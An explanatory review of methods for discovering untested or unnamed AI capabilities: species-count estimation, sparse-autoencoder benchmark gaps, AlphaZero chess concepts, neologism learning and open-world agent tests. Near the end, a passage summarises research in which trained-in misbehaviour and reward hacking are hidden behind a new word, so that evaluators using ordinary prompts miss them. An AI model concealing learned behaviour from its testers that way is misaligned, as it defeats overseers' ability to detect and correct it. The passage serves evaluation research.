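The catch contains information about species that aren't in it. Suppose the ecologist shuffles the 1,000 moths and looks at the last one. Its species is missing from the other 999 only if that species appears once in the whole catch. That is true of 120 moths, so the chance is 120 in 1,000. The next moth the ecologist catches is in almost the same position as that last one, so its chance of belonging to a new species is about the same.

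The number of missing species is much harder to estimate. The 12% could be 1,200 species that each make up 0.01% of all moths, or 12,000 that each make up 0.001%.

The shuffling argument requires that the order of the draws not matter. In ACD it does matter, because the program shows the scientist earlier tasks and prompts it for something different, so the 20% isn't an estimate of this kind. The 20% also depends on how strict the filter is. A scientist can keep combining old topics, for example by requesting a recipe in verse and then a recipe written as a legal contract, and a lenient filter will accept every combination.

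### Counting the theorems a model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies a more elaborate version to language models. Its method, KnowSum, estimates how many items of some kind, such as mathematical theorems, a model knows but hasn't included in its output.

1. Ask the model 30,000 times, with the same prompt, to list 20 theorems.
2. Discard any that don't appear in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki.
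3. Merge different names for the same theorem, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Count how many theorems came up once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use these counts to estimate how many more would appear with further questions.

For a second sample as large as the first, the basic formula in step 5 is

new items ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub> + *n*<sub>3</sub> − …

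If the 1,000 moths included 120 species seen once, 40 seen twice and 15 seen three times, and the later terms were small enough to ignore, another 1,000 moths would add about 120 − 40 + 15 = 95 new species.

For a sample *t* times as large, the terms have weights of *t*, −*t*², *t*³ and so on. Li and colleagues use *t* = 100, so the third weight is a million, and a tiny error in the counts would ruin the answer. They therefore use a smoothed version, which shrinks the weights and drops the later terms. With eight terms, the first two weights change from 100 and −10,000 to about 7.7 and −26.

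| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but the estimated total is higher for GPT-4o because its counts suggest a longer tail of rare theorems. Li and colleagues find this order more plausible, since GPT-4o had more training data.

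Other rows are harder to believe. A model with 3 billion parameters ranks above GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is estimated to know only 201 theorems, probably because it kept listing the same famous ones. The method estimates what a model would eventually produce in reply to the same prompt, which may be far less than it knows. A better prompt would change the figure, as Li and colleagues found when they varied the instructions. They also tested the estimates by hiding part of the data and predicting it. The predictions were very accurate, but these tests went only as far as *t* = 3.

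Even a perfect version would count only unseen members of a class that somebody has already defined. KnowSum can estimate the number of missing theorems because people agree on what a theorem is, keep lists of theorems, and can tell when two names refer to the same one. Similarly, the ecologist's estimate includes moths that would eventually fly into the trap but not beetles that never come near it.

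Skills have no such list. To apply the method, an evaluator would need a rule for deciding when two tasks call on the same skill, and evaluators don't have one for unnamed skills. Li and colleagues run into this problem even with known skills. They would like to count the proof techniques a model knows, but they say machines generally can't identify which techniques a proof uses, especially since complex proofs combine several.

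Evaluators could still borrow the simple rule for exploratory testing. Suppose 50 people independently test a new model and report 200 oddities in total. If 40 of these are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about 20%, which is a good reason to keep testing. If the figure is 1%, more testing by similar people is probably a waste of money. However, somebody has to sort the reports into kinds first, and may file an unfamiliar skill under a familiar heading.

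## Checking benchmark coverage against a model's internal features

Automated Capability Discovery can only propose tests for skills that its scientist model can describe. A model's internal activity might provide a list of things to test without anyone having to write it. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's activity into tens of thousands of features, then looks for features that benchmark questions rarely or never activate.

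### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Looking at these numbers one at a time doesn't help much, because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers assume that models store concepts as directions, which are particular combinations of these numbers, and that a model can hold more concepts than it has numbers because the directions overlap.

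A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to recover these directions. One half turns the activations **x** into a much longer list of feature values, and the other half uses those values to rebuild **x**:

**x** ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>**d**<sub>m</sub>.

Here **d**<sub>1</sub> is the direction of the first feature and *z*<sub>1</sub>, which can't be negative, is how active that feature is. Training reduces the sum of two things:

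loss = (error in rebuilding **x**)² + *λ*(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>).

The second term penalises activity, so most features are zero for any given token. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest values.

Suppose a model has only two activations, with values 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The feature values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, and training favours the smaller total, so it favours the single feature. Preferring fewer features makes sense if a large body of text covers many subjects but each sentence touches on only a few.

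Real autoencoders are far bigger. The one that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied in *DECODE* splits 3,584 activations of Google's model Gemma-2-9B into 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active at once. Researchers don't specify which concepts the features should represent, so in principle a feature could represent a concept that has no name.

### How features get their labels

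Training produces features without names, and there are too many for people to label, so a language model labels them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. Researchers collect a small sample of texts on which the feature is active, including some on which it is only weakly active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a description of 10 to 20 tokens. If a feature responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". If it responds to "freind" and "adress", the label might be "misspelled words".
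3. The language model then gets only the description and predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. Accurate predictions give the label a high score.

### The Competency Gaps method

Bohacek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, first published their method in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. It starts by measuring how active a feature *c* is on a benchmark question *i*:

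*s*(*c*, *i*) = (1 / *n*<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> SAE(*x*<sub>ij</sub>, *c*),

where SAE(*x*<sub>ij</sub>, *c*) is the value of the feature on token *j* of the question and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of tokens. Taking the average per token stops long questions from counting more than short ones.

The coverage of a feature in a benchmark is its total activation over all the questions, divided by the average total for all features:

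coverage(*c*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*(*c*, *i*) / average over all features *c*′ of Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*(*c*′, *i*).

If an autoencoder had three features with totals of 90, 9 and 0, the average would be 33. Dividing each total by that average would give coverage of about 2.73, 0.27 and 0. For a suite of benchmarks, the method averages each feature's coverage across the benchmarks and counts the feature as missing if the average is practically zero.

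These scores can mislead because they are relative. If the first total rose from 90 to 900, the second feature's coverage would fall from 0.27 to 0.03, even though the benchmark would test it as much as before.

A similar formula gives the model's performance on a feature:

performance(*c*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*(*i*) *s*(*c*, *i*) / Σ<sub>i</sub> *s*(*c*, *i*),

where *m*(*i*) is the model's score on question *i*, between 0 and 1. This is an average score in which a question counts for more if the feature is more active on it. Suppose a feature has activations of 6, 3 and 1 on three questions and the model gets only the second one wrong. Its performance on the feature is (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7.

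### What the benchmarks left out

The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using an autoencoder with over 45,000 features. The ten benchmarks test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias, and include GSM8K and BBQ.

A few features had far more coverage than average, and most had much less. The best-covered features were mainly about the start of a new conversation or about sports news, such as "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". The method classed 314 features, about 1%, as missing from the entire suite.

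Single benchmarks missed much more. Each missed at least 30% of the features, except Vectara, which tests whether models' summaries stick to the source. Such gaps may be reasonable, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. Bohacek and colleagues therefore asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of the missing features each benchmark should include. Social IQA, a test of social reasoning, lacked "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody".

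Many of the features that the suite covers least are about the assistant's own instructions, limits and role. One is labelled "The assistant should maintain professional boundaries when asked to roleplay". Another, "The assistant needs to explain its limitations or capabilities", was missing from the suite altogether. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks neglect metacognition.

That conclusion may partly reflect the method, which appears to measure features only on the questions for these ten benchmarks. A feature about the assistant explaining itself is probably most active while the assistant is answering. A separate analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, did include the answers. A feature about rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered, so the neglect seems at least partly real. But leaving out the answers is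 a serious limitation when the aim is to find overlooked skills, because a model may use a skill only while producing its answer.

The most convincing gaps are those anyone can check by reading the benchmark. Using a different model, Qwen3-4B, Bohacek and colleagues found that "compilation" and "computer security" were among the least-covered features in SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. None of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, they looked for pairs of features that rarely occurred together. The pair "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict" made them think of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and another pair suggested the Arab Spring. They confirmed by keyword search and manual review that MMLU has no questions on either event.

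These omissions are real, but the missing topics already have names. Someone could have noticed the lack of compilers in SWE-Bench by reading its list of projects, without using an autoencoder. The method's advantage is that it checks thousands of topics automatically.

### How well do the results hold up?

The scores hardly changed when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. The standard deviation was 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for performance. They also replaced Llama's activations and autoencoder with those of a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and got similar distributions and themes. The themes matched only loosely. For example, a Llama feature about "Explaining time requirements and duration" corresponded to a Gemma feature for "Dates and numeric sequences".

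If another model's autoencoder gives much the same coverage scores, as in this second result, the scores probably reflect the benchmark texts more than anything particular to Llama. They can still be used to find missing topics, but they are less promising for finding a skill that only one model has.

Another result casts doubt on the labels. For a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the features missing from the whole suite included "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though the suite contains two mathematics benchmarks, one made up of competition problems. The feature must respond to something narrower than its label suggests, or to something else.

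Bohacek and colleagues also compared their method, Competency Gaps, with AutoDetect, an earlier system in which language models write questions to find another model's weaknesses. AutoDetect found Llama 3.1 8B weak in 43 of its 116 categories. Competency Gaps flagged 115 of the 116, including 42 of those 43. This overlap is little evidence that the two methods agree, because flagging every category would have recovered all 43.

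They tried to confirm only one weakness by experiment. Qwen3-4B had a low performance score on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% with them. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if names had no effect. They didn't test English names, so any names might have had the same effect. Still, this is the right kind of follow-up, and a larger version would be easy to run.

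### Why a feature isn't a skill

A feature usually indicates that something is present in the text, such as a date or a polite refusal. A low score on a feature means that the model did badly on questions where that feature was active. Qwen3-4B's worst features included "truth" and "prepositions" on SWE-Bench and "Punctuation" on MMLU, but this doesn't show that the model can't use prepositions. Similarly, Llama's low score on a feature about politely rejecting requests doesn't show that it is bad at refusing. Bohacek and colleagues say that an active feature doesn't imply a capability.

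They also acknowledge that question difficulty confounds the performance scores. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones. Any feature active only on the hard questions will score 0.3, whatever it represents. Evaluators could correct for this by comparing questions that other models find equally hard.

Features that are active on very few questions cause a similar problem. If a feature is active on a single question and the model gets it wrong, the feature scores 0 and counts as a gap. The method flagged over 8,000 gaps for Llama beyond those that matched an existing testing tool's categories, and some may rest on very few questions. For some of the other models, the published examples include only features active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions, which seems a sensible minimum.

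A benchmark could activate all of a model's features and still miss some of its skills. For example, language models can identify authors from their prose, presumably by using features for spelling, style and subject matter. Ordinary exam questions activate many of these features, so a coverage table might show no gap even though none of the questions tests whether the model can identify an author.

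### Another autoencoder, another list

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same model and data, changing only those values, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. They recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

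Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a milder result with 96 smaller autoencoders trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared were active less often, had little individual effect on the model's predictions, and mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. The autoencoders seem to have divided that region into different features each time.

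Bohacek and colleagues left out some of the questions, but doing so doesn't test for this. They could train several autoencoders on the same model and report only the gaps that appear in most of them.

Sparse autoencoders may be especially likely to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four types on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The best type recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, so reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of quality, didn't reveal how many features were missing. If a model used an unnamed skill only occasionally, the features for that skill would be among the easiest to miss.

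### Features without a good label

Even if an autoencoder finds a feature for something that has no name, the language model that labels it has only existing words to work with. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that the labelling model might give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that people wouldn't recognise as a concept. An unfamiliar concept could likewise get a familiar name, and then nobody would have a reason to look at it again.

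Plausible labels are often wrong even for simple features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was labelled as third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that features labelled with a meaning failed to respond to that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. Nothing in the labels indicated this difference. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

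Kim and colleagues had three experts sort all 16,384 features of their autoencoder, with a program extending each expert's judgements to the features that the expert hadn't seen. The experts classified 45–51% of the features as well explained and another 43–46% as noise, meaning that they saw no pattern in the texts. These shares are rough, because each expert personally gave a final verdict on only about a hundred features and the program's judgements were much less reliable. When Kim and colleagues used automatic scores alone, 58% of the noisy features in a test set were classified as well explained.

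The experts may well have been right about most of the noise. But a feature that stood for an unfamiliar concept would look the same to them, because they too were searching for a pattern they could put into words. Evaluators who removed the noisy features to clean up their data would remove that one as well. Bohacek and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they included only features with coherent labels in their examples for Qwen3-4B and Mistral 7B.

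A medical case suggests how to find out what such a feature represents. *Glyph* (2026) describes an autoencoder for clinical data in which one imaging feature failed the automatic labelling test. But the feature was among the top 1% of imaging features most closely related to many laboratory results, including measures of inflammation and cholesterol, so the researchers asked radiologists to look at the images. The feature was active in patients whose bowels were severely distended and full of fluid.

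Radiologists already had words for this, so the concept wasn't new. But the feature got attention because of what it was related to, even though it had no usable label. Evaluators of language models could similarly pick out badly labelled features that predict success on a group of questions, then have people read those questions.

### Can autoencoders find unknown concepts?

Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. In two large studies from 2025, simpler methods were better than autoencoders at detecting a given concept in a text, and prompting was better at making a model write about that concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then deprioritized autoencoders.

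Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reply that these studies tested the wrong use, because the researchers in both chose the concept beforehand. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are most useful for finding out which concept matters. For example, one project used them to find what makes people click on news headlines, and its hypotheses held up better than those from other methods. In another, researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet had a feature for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme.

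Researchers compared two sizes of the language model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". This is close to what an evaluator would want. Probably no one would think to include this skill in an evaluation suite, but it is easy to describe and test once someone has pointed it out.

Peng and colleagues explicitly use "unknown" to mean a concept that the researcher couldn't have specified in advance but may already be familiar with. In evaluation terms, autoencoders have helped people find skills that are named but untested, which is useful but different from finding skills that nobody has named.

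Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some weights held at or near random values, so that they could learn much less about the model. These autoencoders detected concepts nearly as well as normal ones (0.69 compared with 0.72), and labels predicted their features' activity nearly as well (0.87 compared with 0.90). A feature with a clear label and a good score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that concept.

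This objection damages some uses more than others. Peng and colleagues point out that a researcher who has found a promising concept can test it directly and no longer needs the autoencoder. For example, even if the features had been random, the keyword search would have shown that questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis were missing. Researchers have no keyword to search for when nobody can describe a feature, so its value depends much more on whether the autoencoder has found something real.

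Scientific models may be a better place to look for new concepts, because they learn from data that people can't read easily. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that researchers mostly judge such models by their predictions and seldom use them as a source of concepts. The AI company Goodfire used interpretability methods on a model of chemical marks on DNA and concluded that the pattern of DNA fragments in blood could help to detect Alzheimer's disease. A simple classifier based on this finding generalised better to a new group of patients than earlier kinds of biomarker. But the concept already had a name, "fragmentomics", and Goodfire's discovery was that it mattered for this disease.

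To establish that a nameless feature is a real concept, researchers would need a test that doesn't rely on describing it. They could show people examples and see whether those people learn to recognise new ones. Researchers have tried a similar approach with concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

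## Chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human concepts in its network. AlphaZero also plays better than any person, so it may have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in the network's internal activity and tried to teach them to grandmasters by example, without putting them into words.

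In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in another chess network. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive the network's strong play. This gives some reason to expect that the deeper layers hold concepts unknown to people, though they might instead hold familiar ones in a form the detector couldn't read.

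### Finding a concept without describing it

AlphaZero's network rates positions and suggests moves, and a search looks ahead along the promising lines of play, then selects one and rejects the others. Schut and colleagues assumed that when one line is clearly better, there is usually a reason, and that this reason appears as a direction in the network's activity, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder.

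They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which means the stronger one would expect to score about 61% against the weaker. Whatever explains the disagreement is probably something AlphaZero learned late. For each position, they looked for a direction **v** that satisfies

**v** · **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every move *t*,

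where **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's activity *t* moves into the chosen line and **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is its activity *t* moves into a rejected one. Suppose the network had only two activations, with values 4 and 1 in the chosen line and 2 and 3 in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives 4 against 2 and passes, while (0, 1) gives 1 against 3 and fails.

Many directions usually satisfy the inequalities, so the method picks the one with the smallest total absolute value across its entries, which leaves most entries at zero. The inequalities also need a margin, or an all-zero direction would satisfy them. Rejected lines that branch off later in the sequence add more inequalities, which makes a direction less likely to fit by chance. If AlphaZero chose a line to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

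A direction found like this may be useless, or apply to a single position, so the next test was whether another network could learn it. This network was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full-strength version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate directions.

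Students that trained on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, and even on ordinary positions they improved less than the students that had studied a concept. So the concept positions seem to be good training for chess in general, and only part of what the students learned from them was specific to the concept.

The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in grandmasters' games, and again from those in AlphaZero's games:

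novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test. A concept might pass because grandmasters have never thought of it, or because they know it but rarely get to use it.

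### The experiment with four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the place of the student network. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts.

1. The players tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. They tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together, and they had a fixed amount of time to take in the concepts.

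| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% after, counting a puzzle as solved if they found AlphaZero's move. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, got worse on 2 and stayed level on 3. If the lessons had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

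Schut and colleagues report a stronger result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, so with that average the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The improvement is probably real but less certain than reported, and the researchers call the study only a proof of concept.

### A queen sacrifice

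For White's ninth move in one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it further along the same diagonal, on g5. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to e3. The position is now the same as the grandmaster's, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

Black castles, which puts the king behind that pawn. After some exchanges in the centre, White's queen is on d4 and Black moves a knight to g4. White ignores the threat to the queen and takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 takes that bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six.

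Players sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but here White gives up the queen and continues developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and White would be lost without the pawn there. That pawn's position is the one difference between AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called the pawn advance "not natural". After the lessons, the grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

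Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They can best describe the concept, roughly, as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, which would fit a great deal of strong chess. They also measured how it relates to named concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture". These clues are useful, but nobody could use them to pick out new examples.

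Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas. If AlphaZero has a new concept here, it concerns when to combine them, so this is a partial example of a skill that existing concepts don't describe. The apparent concept could also be several familiar skills that happen to share a direction in the network.

### Did the players learn a concept or just practise?

The experiment had no control group, so the grandmasters might have improved without learning any of the concepts. By the last round, each had seen AlphaZero's answers to at least 12 puzzles and had good reason to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it matters less for top players, who look for hidden ideas anyway. They may be right, although one of the grandmasters had just scored 0 out of 12.

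The study could have included a control without recruiting more world champions. The four players studied different concepts, so each could also have tried some of another player's puzzles before and after the lessons. If they had improved just as much on those puzzles as on their own, they would mostly have learned to expect strange moves.

Even with that weakness, the design would suit a feature that has no good label, because it never requires anyone to describe the concept.

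### Why chess is easier than language

The method depends on features of chess that language mostly lacks. AlphaZero's search ranks lines of play, so the researchers could look for the reason behind a choice without specifying in advance what kind of reason it was. A language model has no comparable ranking for most of what it writes. Chess also has a fixed rule for deciding who won. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that an invented concept has to prove useful later, and that in open-ended work the tests for this must change as new concepts appear.

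The novelty filter would also be harder to apply to a language model. AlphaZero developed its play separately from people, and its games can be compared with a long record of human ones. A language model learns from human writing, so its concepts are much harder to distinguish from ours.

Chess players are also used to learning from positions without much explanation, so Schut and colleagues didn't need words to convey the concepts. They accept that other subjects may need new words.

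### Teaching a language model a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues for creating new words. Kim also worked on the chess study. The paper's premise is that people and machines categorize the world differently. If researchers call part of a network "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it matches what people mean by sentiment. They are more likely to check if the word is unfamiliar. A word is also short, and people can combine it with other words.

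One objection is that existing language can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. If it is true, an unnamed skill could usually be explained in a paragraph, and the hard part for evaluators is noticing the skill.

To teach a model a new word, researchers add a token to its vocabulary. The token starts with the same list of numbers that represents some neutral word. The researchers then train on questions that end by using the new word to request a certain kind of answer, paired with answers of that kind. Training changes only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

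In an early trial, the word stood for a good answer by the model's own standards. Google's small model Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst. When asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the answers Gemma rated lowest, so the researchers had learned something about its standards from the word.

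### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a newer Gemma model seven words for qualities such as flattery, brevity and giving wrong answers. They then asked it what the words meant, without having shown it any definitions. Its definition of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

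A model could easily make up such a description, so the researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect:

gap closed = (score with description − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the answers used to train it on a word for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. When asked for synonyms of that word, Gemma produced "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average to 15.8 sentences, which closed 65% of the gap between 42.9 and 1.2, even though "lack" had seemed like a mistake.

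The table gives the averages for all seven words. Another model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to a questionnaire.

| In the prompt | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| Long description | 83% |
| Gemma's first synonym | 25% |
| Gemma's best synonym | 39% |

Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect. Asking for a "lack answer" also cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so other companies' models may not share this meaning. The meaning also isn't completely foreign to people, since a "lack answer" could reasonably be one with a lot missing.

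The check measures a description's effect, which isn't quite the same as its accuracy. The long description of the wrong-answer word was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did, although gibberish is only one way of being wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about a method that checks a description by rebuilding the model's internal state from it. The description may be enough to identify that state without explaining much about it.

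### Can new words reveal unnamed skills?

So far, researchers have nearly always chosen a concept before teaching a model a word for it. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that plain instructions work about as well in such cases. On the model Mistral 7B, their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and an ordinary instruction closed 94.8%. For answers aimed at children, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%.

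When asked about the new word for child-friendly answers, Mistral also produced other made-up words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", the second of which it explained as making things simple for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word rather than names for machine concepts.

In a more promising experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a quality that is hard to put into words. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. The researchers still had to define the quality, but they did so with a measurement instead of a description. Evaluators could similarly train a word on a group of unexplained successes and ask the model what the word means.

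In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) use new words for a different purpose. Developers sometimes train a model on data that includes bad behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. If an instruction to behave that way comes before each bad example, the model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent. But users can type the instruction too, so Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new word and removed the word before deployment.

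They taught the word more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, for instance by showing the model two answers and asking which had more of the quality. In the sports test on the model Qwen, the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after the usual method and 0.1% of the time after theirs. Their method also worked for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) but failed for sycophancy and harassment.

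Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it. A tester who uses only ordinary words could therefore miss something the model has learned to do. With access to the model's weights, a program can search for text that brings the behaviour back. On the sports task, the search recovered most of what the usual method leaves exposed in Gemma and about half in OLMo, but it didn't work on Qwen.

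## Open-world evaluations: watching agents at long real tasks

Researchers can also look for overlooked skills by giving an AI agent a long real-world job and reading the record of what it did. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a browser. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this kind of test an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Somebody still has to choose the job, but they don't have to name the skills it requires, whereas the scientist model in Automated Capability Discovery had to name them for every task.

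Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to tell these evaluations from benchmarks.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox, closed off from the outside | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One or a few |
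| Human intervention | People only set up the test | People may clear obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested |
| Method | One score over many runs | Close reading of the agent's logs |

No single dimension decides whether a project counts as an open-world evaluation. In one project, agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. They worked in a sandbox, but the project still counts because it was one long task that people followed closely. Anthropic's search for security holes in the Firefox browser had real-world results, but its main aim was to fix the browser, so Kapoor and colleagues treat it as ordinary use of an agent.

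### How benchmarks err in both directions

Benchmarks can make agents look better than they are. A task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough to train on, so a model may learn to do well on the test without gaining the skill it is meant to measure. Benchmarks also leave out much of the mess of real work. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which many solutions passed the automatic checks but would not have satisfied the software's maintainers.

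An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. It may run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), exceed a limit on requests, or get stuck on a badly made button. A person could step in and clear any one of these obstacles in a minute, but couldn't do that for hundreds of test items. Cost also keeps benchmark tasks small. The compiler project cost about $20,000, and few evaluators could afford several hundred tasks of that size.

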